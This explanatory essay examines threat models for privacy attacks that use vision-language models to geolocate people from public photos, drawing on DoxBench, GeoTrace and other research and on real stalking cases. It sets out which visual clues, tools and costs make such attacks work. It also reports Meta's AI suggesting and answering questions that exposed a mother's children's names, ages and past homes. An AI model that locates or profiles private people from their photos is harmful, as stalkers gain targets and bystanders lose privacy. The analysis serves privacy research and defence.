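# Privacy attacks on people through their public photos: the black-box attacker who knows nothing about the target

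## What a threat model for photo-based privacy attacks contains

A photo-based privacy attack is an attempt to learn something private about a person from pictures that anyone can see. The private fact might be the person's age or income, but most of the research concerns location, such as where somebody lives or where they were on a given evening. Geolocation, the task of working out where a photo was taken, used to require patience or special software. Now a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) will often attempt it for anyone who uploads a picture and asks.

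How much people should worry about posting photos depends on who is looking. A former colleague who knows which town a woman moved to has a much easier job than a stranger who has only her selfie, so a test that gives the model the town's name shows little about what the stranger could do. Security researchers therefore write down a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, explains that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The claim that a photo is safe to post has the same defect until it specifies which attackers the photo is safe from.

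Lists of a threat model's parts vary a little. The 2019 guide and the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025) both name goals, knowledge and capabilities. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, add the attacker's budget, such as a cap on the number of queries. For photos, it helps to split capabilities into access and resources, which makes four parts. Almost anyone has the access, so resources (money, time and skill) largely determine how many people an attacker can target.

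### One selfie, four parts

Suppose a stranger comes across a public selfie and wants to know roughly where the woman in it lives.

The attacker's goal needs a numerical threshold before anyone can test whether he reaches it. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scale: a guess within 1 km of the true location counts as street level, 25 km as city level, 200 km as region, 750 km as country and 2,500 km as continent. California's privacy law is stricter, treating location within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 564 metres) as precise geolocation, a category of sensitive personal information. A guess that misses by 20 km succeeds at city level but doesn't help someone who wants to wait outside the target's home, though it may be enough to add local details to a phishing email. The number of guesses also matters, because top-1 scoring counts only the model's single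 best guess, while top-3 scoring counts the best of three. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), language models inferred personal facts from Reddit posts with a best accuracy of about 85% for top-1 and 95% for top-3.

Geolocation also finds only where the camera was, which may not be what the stranger wants to know. A selfie from a beach bar, for example, reveals the location of the bar. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of test photos called DoxBench, separates two harms. A picture of an identifiable person in any location exposes a passing fact about her routine. The other harm is exposing a lasting fact about a household, which a picture of a home or its fenced garden does even if nobody is in the frame, so a selfie on her own porch causes both harms.

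Auxiliary information is anything the attacker knows about the target beyond the photo, such as a name, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), or the target's part of the social graph, a platform's record of who connects to whom. Most privacy attacks need some of it, according to *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of a hospital that publishes five patient records without names. A reader who knows that their 27-year-old male neighbour visited that hospital can find the only record that matches his age and gender and learn his diagnosis. Linking an unnamed or pseudonymous record to a particular person in this way is called re-identification. Geolocation can help with it, because a few attributes such as location, gender and date of birth single out half of the US population, as Staab and colleagues note.

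A threat model needs to treat metadata separately from what the picture shows. Metadata is data that a device or platform stores with a photo or post, such as GPS coordinates, the time or the type of phone. *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (2019) describes the risk on Twitter, where location metadata was part of a stream that was public by default. An attacker who can read coordinates from a file doesn't need a model to infer the location, so a fair test of what a picture reveals starts by removing the coordinates.

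Even without metadata or auxiliary information, the attacker has a prior, which is his belief about where a photo was taken before he sees it. People take far more photos in cities than in deserts, so a city is more likely. Auxiliary information narrows the prior. For example, if he learns that the target studies at a particular university, he can rule out most locations before he opens the photo.

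The threat model covers the attacker's access to both the picture and the model. The picture is public, and the attacker uses the model by typing a question into a chatbot and reading the answer. This is black-box access, which means using a model only through its inputs and outputs, without seeing its weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data. White-box access lets an attacker inspect both, and NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between. Papers use these labels inconsistently. Suciu and colleagues found one paper whose black-box attacker knows the full set of features a model uses, and another whose black-box attacker has only the raw data.

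"Black-box" describes an attacker's ignorance of the model, which in photo-based attacks is likely to be confused with ignorance of the person. A woman's former husband with a chatbot subscription has black-box access, but he also knows her name, her job and her mother's address. NIST's classification of attacks by "attacker knowledge" also refers to knowledge of the machine-learning system. An attacker with public images, black-box access and no auxiliary information is a minimal-information attacker, the kind Luo and colleagues assume.

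The last part of the threat model is the attacker's budget. For text, Staab and colleagues took about 112 hours to label 520 Reddit profiles by hand, while language models came close to human accuracy at a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. For photos, Shi and colleagues put the cost of their attack at about 12 cents an image with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 17 cents with Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Running it on a thousand strangers' selfies would cost less than $200, so an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim first.

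### Training-data attacks and inference from a supplied photo

Much of the writing on AI and privacy concerns a different problem, memorisation, in which a language model stores pieces of its training data and can reproduce them. An attacker may try to extract those pieces, or use membership inference to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The overlap in vocabulary can mislead readers, but *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the difference between memorisation and inference as fundamental.

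In a photo attack, the attacker supplies the photo rather than extracting a secret from the model's training data, so the selfie may be an hour old even if the model finished training a year ago. Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation threatens only data from the training set, while inference threatens any data that someone shows to the model. In one of their examples, a commuter complains in a comment about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre, without leaking anything from its training data.

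The victims also differ. A training-data attack can hurt the people whose records the model trained on, and the company that owns the model if the company loses secrets. In a photo attack, the model does its ordinary job and its owner loses no data, but the attack harms a third person who may never have used the product. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) calls that person a bystander and describes the model as an inference engine in these attacks and a data store in training-data leakage.

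Official categories fit photo-based privacy attacks badly. For generative AI, NIST defines a privacy compromise as unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of the AI system, such as its training data, its weights or the documents it can consult. NIST also uses "attribute inference" more narrowly than the name suggests, to mean working out sensitive attributes of training records. A stranger who uploads someone's selfie and gets back the name of a suburb has done neither. NIST's "misuse enablement" comes closer, but it covers attackers who get round a model's restrictions, so it doesn't apply if the model simply answers.

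The distinction matters in practice because the established defences protect training data. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from a model about any single record in its training set, but it does not protect people whose photos were never in that set.

A model can recognise a Melbourne junction only because its training data included something about Melbourne. If that data also included the target's own photo with a caption, a correct answer might come from memorisation rather than inference. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit data for memorisation and found none beyond a few common URLs and quotations. Tests on photos need a similar check, or new photos.

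Most AI privacy research studies other risks. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 AI privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Training-data leakage accounted for 48.4% of the papers, and indirect attribute inference, which includes image geolocation, accounted for 5.8%. The sorting was 96% accurate on a sample of 50 papers, so the size of the gap is more reliable than the exact shares.

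### The Matsuoka case

Photo-based attacks do not strictly need AI. On 1 September 2019, a man followed Ena Matsuoka, a singer in a Japanese pop group, to her home in Tokyo and assaulted her. According to *Selfie warning* (2019), a BBC report carried by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, he told police that he had zoomed in on one of her selfies, seen a railway station reflected in her eyes, and identified it with Google Street View. He waited there until she appeared. He had also studied videos from inside her flat to work out which floor she lived on. A Tokyo court sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2020. He did not contest the facts, according to Ryall's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol Ena Matsuoka*.

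Most of the detail about his method comes from Japanese press reports of what he told police. In Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019), an Associated Press story, a police official confirms the arrest and its connection with those reports but declines to discuss specifics. The accounts also differ on how he found her home. The AP reports that he worked out where she lived from other images she had shared, such as pictures of her apartment. The BBC reports that he followed her there from the station. If the BBC is right, he used the photos only to identify the station.

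He was not a minimal-information attacker either. Police described him as an avid fan, he knew who she was, and Ryall reports that he had stalked her for some time before the attack. The case does show that a patient person with free tools can work out a location from a close-up of a face. According to the AP article in The Washington Times (2019), it is unclear how common the method is. Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million residents were victims of stalking with technology in 2019, but that figure is not specific to photos. Luo and colleagues restaged the case in DoxBench, which includes a class of photos with reflections in car bodies and glass.

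### From GPS tags to general models

Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigations site Bellingcat, told the BBC in 2019 that sharper images and more reference imagery both raise the chance of placing a photo. Automatic geolocation grew mainly out of reference imagery that ordinary people supplied. Phones and cameras wrote GPS coordinates into picture files, and *Cybercasing the Joint*, by Friedland and Sommer, warned that many users did not realise when they were publishing them. The paper coined "cybercasing" for using these tags in real-world attacks. The tags also gave researchers millions of photos with known locations, which they could use to place photos that had no tag. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) matched a new picture against a database of about 6.5 million tagged ones. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it placed 16% of just over 200 test photos within 200 km of the truth,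 up to 30 times better than chance. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) divided the earth into 26,263 cells and used 126 million tagged photos to train a neural network to pick the likeliest cell. It placed 3.6% of 2.3 million Flickr photos at street level and 10.1% at city level. Training took two and a half months on 200 processor cores, more computing than a stalker could be expected to afford. Shi and colleagues point out that an attacker no longer needs a specialised system or any training of his own, because general-purpose models combine visual cues with geographic knowledge. The public noticed this in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through intermediate steps before answering. Mireshghallah and Li report that people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT and often got the right place back.

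## What the attacker is assumed not to know

The people who tried ChatGPT on photos of bars and street corners in 2025 did not need to know who had taken them. Luo and colleagues formalize this in their threat model, where the attacker has public images and a capable model but no "private or auxiliary information about the target individual". This wording doesn't settle whether the attacker may read the caption under the photo or look things up. The wording matters beyond their own paper because later researchers have reused their photos and attack method.

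### The DoxBench attacker, clause by clause

Luo and colleagues describe the attackers as "technically proficient, non-expert" people. They don't define proficiency, but for their human comparison group they define a non-expert as an ordinary internet user with less than six months' experience of working out locations. The main test requires little proficiency, since the prompt was "Where is it?" plus instructions on the format of the answer. GeoMiner, a second attack in the paper, requires slightly more, because one model lists the clues in a photo and another uses the list to guess the location.

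Being a non-expert also holds an attacker back less than it used to. This attacker doesn't know which plants grow in which climate or what licence plates look like in different countries, as a human expert would, but he can get that information from his model. The clause therefore barely restricts the expertise he can use, even though it limits his own skill.

The attacker is assumed to lack information such as the target's identity, IP address, GPS coordinates and social connections. "Such as" is the source's wording, so the list is not exhaustive. It doesn't mention captions, posting dates or the target's other posts. A later sentence in the source implicitly rules out captions by saying that the attacker relies exclusively on public images.

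Those images are assumed to come from social media platforms, carry no geotags or other location metadata, and show private or public spaces. The plural "images" allows the attacker to collect many photos from one account and compare them, but the experiments test one photo at a time. The researchers took all 500 photos in the main set themselves, some from a car and others on foot, so a DoxBench photo never had a caption or posting history for the attacker to ignore. They kept the GPS coordinates to score the answers and left out the insides of private homes for legal and ethical reasons.

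The test may also have given the model a hint that the threat model doesn't include. Answers had to follow a structured address format, and the parts that the team passed to Google's geocoding service included a state and a ZIP code. If the prompt asked for those fields, it suggested that the photo was taken in the United States.

Under the last clause, the attacker has unrestricted access to leading models, which "may" come with image zooming, internet search and other tools. Luo and colleagues used search only with o3, in two smaller supplementary tests, and o3 did much better with search than without it. Most of the DoxBench results therefore describe an attacker with fewer tools than the threat model allows. The team presents the attacker as a baseline and accepts that auxiliary information would make the leak worse.

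### Five published attackers

Four papers from 2026 describe attackers closely related to this one, though all four are mainly about defences that edit a photo before its owner posts it, so that a model guesses wrong. Shi and colleagues (2026) pair an attack, GeoTrace, with a defence, GeoShift. Two different defences are both called *GeoCloak*. The one by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) is an agent that keeps editing a photo until its own model can no longer work out where it was taken. The one by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) is a tool that changes one telling detail, such as a road sign. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) is designed to protect identity and relationships as well as location.

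| Attacker | Excluded | Allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Identity, IP address, GPS coordinates, social connections, geotags. No mention of captions, timestamps or posting history | Public images; any leading model; zooming, internet search and other tools | Distance from the true location; within 1,850 feet counts as precise |
| Shi and colleagues | Captions, identity, posting history, time of capture, coarse location hints | One image; commercial reasoning models with web search | Within 1, 25, 200, 750 or 2,500 km |
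| Wu and colleagues | The original, unedited photo; metadata. No mention of captions or account data | Any model and method; one tested attacker searches the web | Correct city, state or country, with city as the main measure |
| Xu and colleagues | The user's device, private metadata and all non-visual signals, including IP address, account metadata and device fingerprints | Repeated questions to a model; checks on public maps and other open sources | Correct city or a smaller administrative area |
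| Jin and colleagues | Private metadata, data in the photo file, and facts about the victim beyond the image and public information | Text readers, face recognisers, search engines, public maps, any model | Within 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 100 km; within 10 km counts as a privacy failure |

Only Shi and colleagues explicitly state that the attacker lacks captions, posting history and coarse hints. Xu and colleagues rule out captions indirectly, by excluding non-visual signals. Wu and colleagues specify the least about the person, but they state that the attacker never sees the unedited photo. Jin and colleagues also limit him to the edited one. The edited copy would protect very little if the owner had already sent the original to a group chat.

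Some of the exclusions describe the defence more than the attacker. Xu and colleagues treat IP addresses and account metadata as "out of scope", so GeoCloak does nothing about them, whether or not a real attacker has them. Jin and colleagues likewise don't aim to stop people inside the platform, attackers with private knowledge of the victim, or privacy experts who investigate at length. These limits are reasonable for a photo editor, but they don't show that such attackers are rare.

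The papers define success differently, as the success column shows, so their percentages are hard to compare. A guess that lands 15 km from the camera but inside the same large city counts as a success in both GeoCloak papers and under Shi and colleagues' 25 km threshold, but not under Jin and colleagues' 10 km threshold. A guess that is only 3 km off but across a municipal boundary meets both distance thresholds but fails the GeoCloak papers' test for the right city, although it would be far more useful to a stalker than the first.

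Luo and colleagues say that California's definition of precise geolocation covers location data that comes from a device, so a model's guess from a picture doesn't obviously fit it. The 1,850-foot threshold is a sensible way to judge harm, but a guess within that distance isn't automatically a breach of the law.

Loose definitions of success can also lead later papers to claim that people were identified. Xu and colleagues cite the DoxBench paper for "up to 99% de-anonymization success rates". The closest figure in that paper is o3's 99.02% for naming the right metropolitan area, such as greater Los Angeles, which isn't enough to identify anyone. That figure must also exclude the roughly one in five photos for which o3 gave no usable answer.

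### Three kinds of knowledge

The phrase "no auxiliary information" does not distinguish between three kinds of knowledge: facts about the target, such as her name, town or employer; general knowledge of the world, such as which languages use which script; and information from the public web that a search engine or map service returns during the attack.

All five attackers get a great deal of general knowledge from the model, and none of the papers treats it as auxiliary. This seems right, because the same knowledge works on everybody's photos and the attacker doesn't have to gather it for a particular victim. But it also means that he never starts from nothing, and one of the DoxBench measures is flawed on this point.

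GLARE measures, in bits, how far a model's answers narrow the search area, with each bit halving the area left. It starts from all the land on Earth, about 148 million square kilometres, and treats every part as equally likely. But any sensible attacker would already assume that a photo is more likely to come from a city than a desert, so some of the narrowing that GLARE measures doesn't come from the model.

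Facts about the target change the starting point much more. On its single best guesses, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 16.3 bits (the paper multiplies this by 100). An attacker who already knew that the target lived in California would start with an area of roughly 424,000 square kilometres. Using that area in the same formula reduces GPT-5's score to about 9.7 bits. The attacker learns less from the same answers because he already knew which state the target lived in.

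Papers differ on whether the public web counts as auxiliary data. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to link some unnamed interviews with scientists to their published work. Li assumes access to "arbitrary information on the public internet" as auxiliary data. Luo and colleagues also allow internet search but describe their attacker as having no auxiliary information. Li's attacker would start with none by their usage, since the interviews carry no names, while o3 with search switched on would have auxiliary data by Li's.

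In re-identification, auxiliary data usually means a second set of records to match against the unnamed one, which for Li is the scientific literature. In DoxBench, it means facts that the attacker already holds about a particular person. Each definition suits its own problem, but neither is enough for photos, because a search can return facts about the world or about the target. For example, the attacker learns about the world if he searches for the countries that use a certain design of street sign, but about the target if he searches for the surname on a letterbox. It makes more sense to classify each search by what it returns than to ask whether the attacker could search at all.

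In a worked example from Shi and colleagues, a model was given a photo of a row of shops and no facts about the photographer. From the retailers, buildings and road markings, it concluded that this was an upmarket development in the United States, an inference that requires only general knowledge. It then settled on one shopping district in Austin, Texas, reasoning that all the retailers had branches there. Web search, which GeoTrace uses at this stage, can check that kind of detail. The final answer gave coordinates and named the apartment building from which the model thought the picture had been taken. If the model was right about the building and the photographer lived there, it had found the photographer's home address.

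Some threat models both exclude and allow the same fact. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), another paper on defences, the attacker has no "privileged data" such as account-level metadata, an IP address or embedded geotags, but he may retrieve material from the web and combine photos with "publicly available context". A home town listed on a public profile fits both descriptions. The threat model in Jin and colleagues' paper has a similar overlap. It excludes facts about the victim except those that follow from the image and public information, so it allows the attacker to find and use her public staff page. He then knows where she works and is no longer a minimal-information attacker.

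### Information available and information used

The DoxBench attacker collects his images from social media platforms, where he would normally have seen the account's name, the caption, the date and often a grid of other photos. In the threat model, he doesn't possess this information, though it would be more accurate to say that he doesn't use it.

The kinds of information the attacker is assumed not to have differ a good deal in how easily he could get them. An ordinary visitor to a profile can't see the user's IP address, although the platform can. Exact coordinates are often unavailable too, because platforms may strip them from the file during upload. A list of friends may be public or private, depending on the platform and the user's settings. The caption and the posting date are usually visible. So "no auxiliary information" covers some things the attacker can't get and others he would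 have to deliberately ignore.

An account's name falls in between, since it may be the person's full legal name or a pseudonym that means nothing to a stranger. An attacker can therefore be ignorant of the target's identity and still read a caption that mentions her street. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither the target's identity nor the captions, but the two assumptions aren't equally realistic.

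Some photos do reach strangers with little information about who posted them. Xu and colleagues include e-commerce listings among their sources, and Jin and colleagues include forums and large messaging groups. A picture forwarded to a group of several hundred people may arrive with no caption or link to the original account. A photo of a bicycle for sale in front of a garage may appear under an invented username. For photos like these, the minimal-information attacker is realistic.

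The assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the target is less natural for someone who collects photos in bulk. He could keep the image files and discard the pages they came from, but he would gain almost nothing, because a caption is only a few words and costs very little to send to the model with the picture. Researchers have a good reason to leave the caption out, since they want to know what the picture alone reveals, but an attacker who only wants the answer does not.

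The same issue arises with the rest of the target's account. Shi and colleagues exclude posting history from their threat model, but then discuss an attacker who cross-checks several photos from one place. If GeoShift moved each photo to a different false location, the contradictions could reveal the edits, so they suggest using the same false location for all photos from one place. That advice only makes sense if the attacker can see more than one post. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the attacker's goals include finding areas a user visits frequently, which is hard to do from a single picture. Jin and colleagues leave previously shared content to future work.

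### Facts that the picture puts back

A photo may reveal things about the target that the threat model assumes the attacker doesn't know. In DoxBench, Luo and colleagues sort photos into three risk levels, two of which require "personal imagery", in which one person is the main subject and is reasonably identifiable. They exclude pictures in which a human couldn't re-identify the person. At those two levels, the attacker therefore has a recognisable picture of the target, even though he doesn't have her identity.

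What the attacker can do with a face depends on who he is and which tools he has. A neighbour would recognise it, but a stranger would need something like a face recogniser, which Jin and colleagues explicitly allow. The DoxBench threat model permits "external tool invocation", which might or might not include one. Its tests score only the location, so they can't show whether a model could have named the person, or whether a name would have improved the location guess. The team also placed a supplementary set of 50 Google Street View images at the highest risk level even though the faces were blurred, which seems inconsistent with its own requirement that the person be identifiable.

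Part of an address can also be visible in the photo. Luo and colleagues staged more than 100 scenes, taking particular care to include features such as house numbers and licence plates. A house number alone fits thousands of homes, so the attacker also needs the street, which the model is trying to work out. If the model gets the street right, public property records may then supply the name that the attacker was assumed not to know.

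A licence plate carries two of the three kinds of knowledge. Recognising the state or country that issued it from its design takes only general knowledge. Its number belongs to a single vehicle, which makes it a fact about the target for anyone able to look it up. In DoxBench's analysis of the clues that three models relied on, licence plate patterns and the text of street signs were among the ten most common categories. The word "patterns" suggests that the models were mostly using the design.

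The later papers differ in how much evidence of location they leave in the photos. Shi and colleagues removed famous landmarks, visible metadata and anything else that directly revealed the location, first with an automatic filter and then by hand. They kept ordinary signs, and signage was a clue in 69.2% of the photos that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km. Wu and colleagues dropped photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, arguing that someone who fills the frame with the Eiffel Tower probably wants people to know that they are in Paris. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73.0% of the photos they dropped and 48.3% of those they kept, although the attacker knew equally little about the people behind both sets.

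A photo can even reveal social connections. Jin and colleagues marked pairs of people in pictures and asked four models to choose one of six labels for each pair, including friends, family and colleagues. The models were right for 67.5% to 73.1% of the pairs. Such a label is much less informative than a list of named friends, but it gives the attacker information about the target's relationships that he didn't have at the start. Of the four things the DoxBench attacker lacks, an IP address is the only one that a picture of people outside a house would be unlikely to reveal or suggest.

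All of these threat models fix what the attacker knows at the start. A model with search can learn more within a single request, for example by reading a name off a parcel on the porch and looking it up. An attacker that started with no auxiliary information then has some, which a score based on distance alone won't show. To detect this, researchers would have to log what the model searched for.

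## What access to a deployed model gives the attacker

Black-box access sounds like a handicap, but how much of one depends on what the attacker wants.

### Attacks on a model and attacks through one

Black-box access limits an attacker who wants information about the model or its training data. He has to infer whether someone's medical record was in that data from small differences in the model's responses. Some attacks that reconstruct training data use the model's internal representations, which a black-box user can't see.

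An attacker who asks where a selfie was taken wants an answer the service is built to provide. Reading the model's weights wouldn't tell him where the person in it lives. Luo and colleagues compare this attack with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into giving out forbidden knowledge such as weapon designs. Both can give an ordinary person an expert's abilities, but the private details in a photo attack come from the photo the user supplies rather than from knowledge inside the model.

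Having the weights would still help the attacker a little. He could retrain the model to get better at geolocation, as Shi and colleagues say some earlier researchers did, or to stop refusing, but he doesn't need to do either. Having only black-box access is a bigger problem for people who design protections, because their edits to photos have to fool models they can't inspect.

### One photo, from upload to answer

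One DoxBench photo shows a self-driving Waymo car with buildings reflected in the curved surface of its sensor. An attacker could upload the photo to the web version of OpenAI's o3 and ask where it was taken.

The attacker controls the picture and the question, but not much else. The company gives the model standing instructions along with the question, and the attacker normally can't read them. The service may also shrink the picture, which could make a distant sign illegible.

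The model then reasons about the image, and the attacker reads whatever version of that reasoning the company displays. For the Waymo photo, the displayed text included a discussion of whether the reflection showed the Century Plaza Towers in Los Angeles, a note that Waymo operates nearby, and a suggestion to check other images. The model can zoom in or search the web without the attacker telling it when to do so. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 and GPT-4o turn visual clues into text searches, which lose visual detail and often produce unreliable matches.

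In this case o3's final answer was Century City, and the researchers could confirm it because their phones had recorded the coordinates. A real attacker has no such record, and a wrong address can look as convincing as a right one, so he has to check the answer himself, on a street-level map or in person.

Programmers can also reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests directly and gives them more control. Luo and colleagues chose a dated version of o3 and set how much effort it put into reasoning, whereas a company can change the model behind its website without telling anyone. But the API version they used had no tools, so their attacker had to give up some of this control to use a model that could search.

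### What zooming and search add

To measure how much the tools helped, Luo and colleagues retested photos on which o3 had failed without them, either by missing the location by more than 30 km or by giving no usable answer. They describe picking 10 failures at random from each of their three risk levels and re-running them by hand in the web version. The median top-1 error fell from 64.19 km to 26.72 km, and the number of photos placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine.

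Re-running only the photos that o3 got wrong exaggerates the gain from tools. If o3 gets a certain kind of photo right half the time, more or less by luck, then asking again about the misses with nothing changed will produce correct answers for about half of them. The team used settings meant to make the API's answers repeatable, but the web version is set up differently and would probably have answered some photos differently even with its tools switched off. The design also can't detect any harm that tools do. A search can lead a model away from a correct first guess, but the sample excluded photos that o3 had already placed correctly.

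The published answer rates also fit a sample of 33 photos rather than 30. One of the supposed failures counts as correct at neighbourhood level, which is hard to reconcile with an error of more than 30 km.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though. Without tools, o3 found the right neighbourhood for 71 photos, roughly 15% of the whole dataset. With tools, it did so for nine of about 33 photos, or 27%, even though these were harder than average. Other differences between the web version and the API could account for some of the gap, but tools are the obvious candidate. It is unclear whether zooming or searching helped more, since the team switched on both together.

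A smaller test avoids the selection problem. The team gave o3 all 50 of its extra Google Street View images, with and without tools. With tools, the share of guesses within 1,850 feet rose from 16% (eight photos) to 34% (17 photos), and the median error fell from 6.42 km to 1.09 km. Nine extra hits are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction matches the other test.

Street View images are online, so o3 may have seen some of them in training or found them by searching. Seeing them in training should have helped both with and without tools, so it wouldn't explain the difference. Search is the bigger worry, because a model that found the same scene on the web would be looking up the answer rather than inferring it. Zhang and colleagues point out that o3 searches with text, which makes a direct match less likely but doesn't rule one out. A selfie on somebody's porch may have no matching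 image online.

The attacker can also add tools. Zhang and colleagues built GEO-Detective, an agent that rates how difficult a photo looks and then chooses among several methods, including a reverse image search for similar pictures. It still uses the models as black boxes. On average it beat o3 by only about 3 to 5%, although it improved on GPT-4o by up to 8% on difficult images. Anyone with an o3 subscription could therefore already do most of what a custom-built agent can do.

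Reverse image search makes the contamination problem worse. Zhang and colleagues took their main test photos from a collection drawn largely from Flickr, so a search could lead back to the original page and its location tag. They also tested on DoxBench, whose photos date from April 2025, to avoid photos the models might have seen in training. DoxBench is now public, so searches in later tests might find its photos online too.

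A real attacker can use methods that researchers have to exclude from their tests. For example, a reverse image search may lead him to the original post, where he can find the answer, but the same search would invalidate a test.

### What the attack costs

Shi and colleagues report that GeoTrace costs $0.117 per image with GPT-5-mini and $0.173 with Gemini-3-Flash, which is a useful measure of the resources this threat model assumes. Gemini-3-Flash was also more accurate, placing 25.71% of photos within 1 km, against 16.95% for GPT-5-mini. The cost per photo placed within 1 km is therefore about 69 cents with GPT-5-mini and 67 cents with Gemini-3-Flash, so the attacker has little reason to choose the cheaper model.

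These figures leave out the work of checking the answers. Even with the better model, the attacker gets roughly three wrong answers for every right one, and he can't tell which is right without checking. How much this matters depends on how many targets he has. Someone obsessed with one woman can spend a weekend looking at the places the model suggests, but someone with a thousand strangers' selfies has to automate the checking too or have a use for unreliable answers. Phishing is one such use, because an email that mentions the wrong town fails but costs almost nothing to send.

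The price also excludes the cost of writing the software. An attacker who uses the web version of a chatbot doesn't need any, but has to spend a few minutes on each photo.

### What the service adds unasked

A chatbot service may have information that its user didn't type. It can receive his IP address, which often reveals his rough location, and it may store facts from earlier conversations that he can't always delete easily. Sherwood News' *Meta’s AI app “memory” raises privacy concerns* describes a Washington Post test in which sensitive details were harder to remove from Meta's AI app than from ChatGPT or Gemini.

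Information a service has stored about a user can spoil the informal tests that people post online. Suppose a man in Leeds uploads a picture of his own street, using the account he used last month to ask about plumbers in Leeds. If the model replies "Leeds", he may be alarmed at how much it can infer from a photo of brick houses, when it might have relied on his earlier question. The stored information can also make the model look less capable than it is, if it biases a guess about a holiday photo towards his home.

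An attacker's location is little help in finding a randomly chosen stranger. It is more useful if he lives in the same town as the target, as a neighbour or former partner is likely to. The service might then use his location to narrow the search, even if he never mentions the town.

Most of the DoxBench results come from the API, where stored memories are less of a concern. They are a greater concern in the re-run with tools, which used the web version, because its description doesn't mention a fresh account or memory settings. If the service retained information from earlier photos, dozens of pictures from California could have biased later guesses toward California. The share of guesses in the right state rose from 92.59% to 100%, though the tools could easily explain that. A cleaner test would use a new account with memory switched off, and photos from many places to which the tester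 has no connection.

### The Meta AI case

A chatbot built into a social network can add far more than its user's location. Facebook introduced AI question-answering tools in June 2026. *Facebook's new AI tools offer more of the same* (Bonk, 2026) described them as another chatbot to ask for restaurant recommendations. About three months later, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car.

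*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Robins hadn't named the girl in the video or in her other posts on the account. When she viewed the copy of the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" She clicked on it, and the reply named both of her daughters, including the one who wasn't in the car. Another suggestion led to their ages, which the system worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements. Much of this material seems to have come from relatives, including a newborn photo that the children's grandmother had shared.

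Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) reports that another suggested question was where Robins lived. She said the system combined old posts about previous homes with newer information, although the video had no location attached, and that it produced a photo she had deleted years earlier.

Robins's account is only partly confirmed. She shared screenshots of the suggested questions, and Meta accepted that she should not have received them. A spokesperson said that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts, that its answers used information the user could already access, and that the company had fixed the problem. According to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), Meta also said that it had "missed the mark". Meta's reply doesn't settle whether the photo had been deleted, and a relative might have kept a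 copy on another page. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in an incident database, states the deletion as fact, but its summary is AI-generated and the claim is Robins's own.

Meta's statement about access matters most for judging what an attacker could do. Robins was presumably using her own account, which let her see anything her mother shared only with friends and family. If Meta is right, a stranger asking the same question would have got an answer based only on posts he could see, and it might have been much less detailed. Repeating the questions from an unconnected account would test this.

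Even if the access limits work perfectly, the feature makes an attack easier. A former partner who is still Facebook friends with the grandmother could always have read ten years of her posts, but most people wouldn't bother. A tool that reads the posts and suggests the next question removes that effort.

Such limits may not always hold. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees worried that Muse, the company's AI agent, might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. These concerns were unconfirmed. It is unclear how closely the agent is related to the feature Robins used, which Marketplace calls Muse and the September reports call Meta AI.

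In this case, the system had an account name, family connections and years of posts, none of which Robins supplied when she clicked. It therefore wasn't a minimal-information attack, and the reports don't suggest that the system recognised the girl's face or worked out the home address from the scenery. A threat model that lists only what the attacker knows would show Robins with just a video and a chatbot, so it also needs to list the information available to the service.

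### What providers can see and refuse

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the company that runs it receives the photo and the question, usually tied to an account, and its staff or contractors may read them. In Smith's *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025), contract workers who review conversations to improve Meta's AI describe seeing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A stalker who uploads a woman's selfies could leave similar details about himself. The upload also puts her picture in the records of a company that she may never have dealt with.

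Reviewing conversations to improve a product is different from looking for stalkers, whose conversations may not look unusual. Other people ask where a photo was taken because they found it in a dead relative's album or want to visit the beach it shows. A stalker asks the same question, and the model can't tell whether the person asking took the picture. A provider can prohibit locating private individuals, but to enforce that policy it has to recognise when someone is doing so. A single upload provides very little evidence, though a thousand different women's selfies from one account would be easier to notice.

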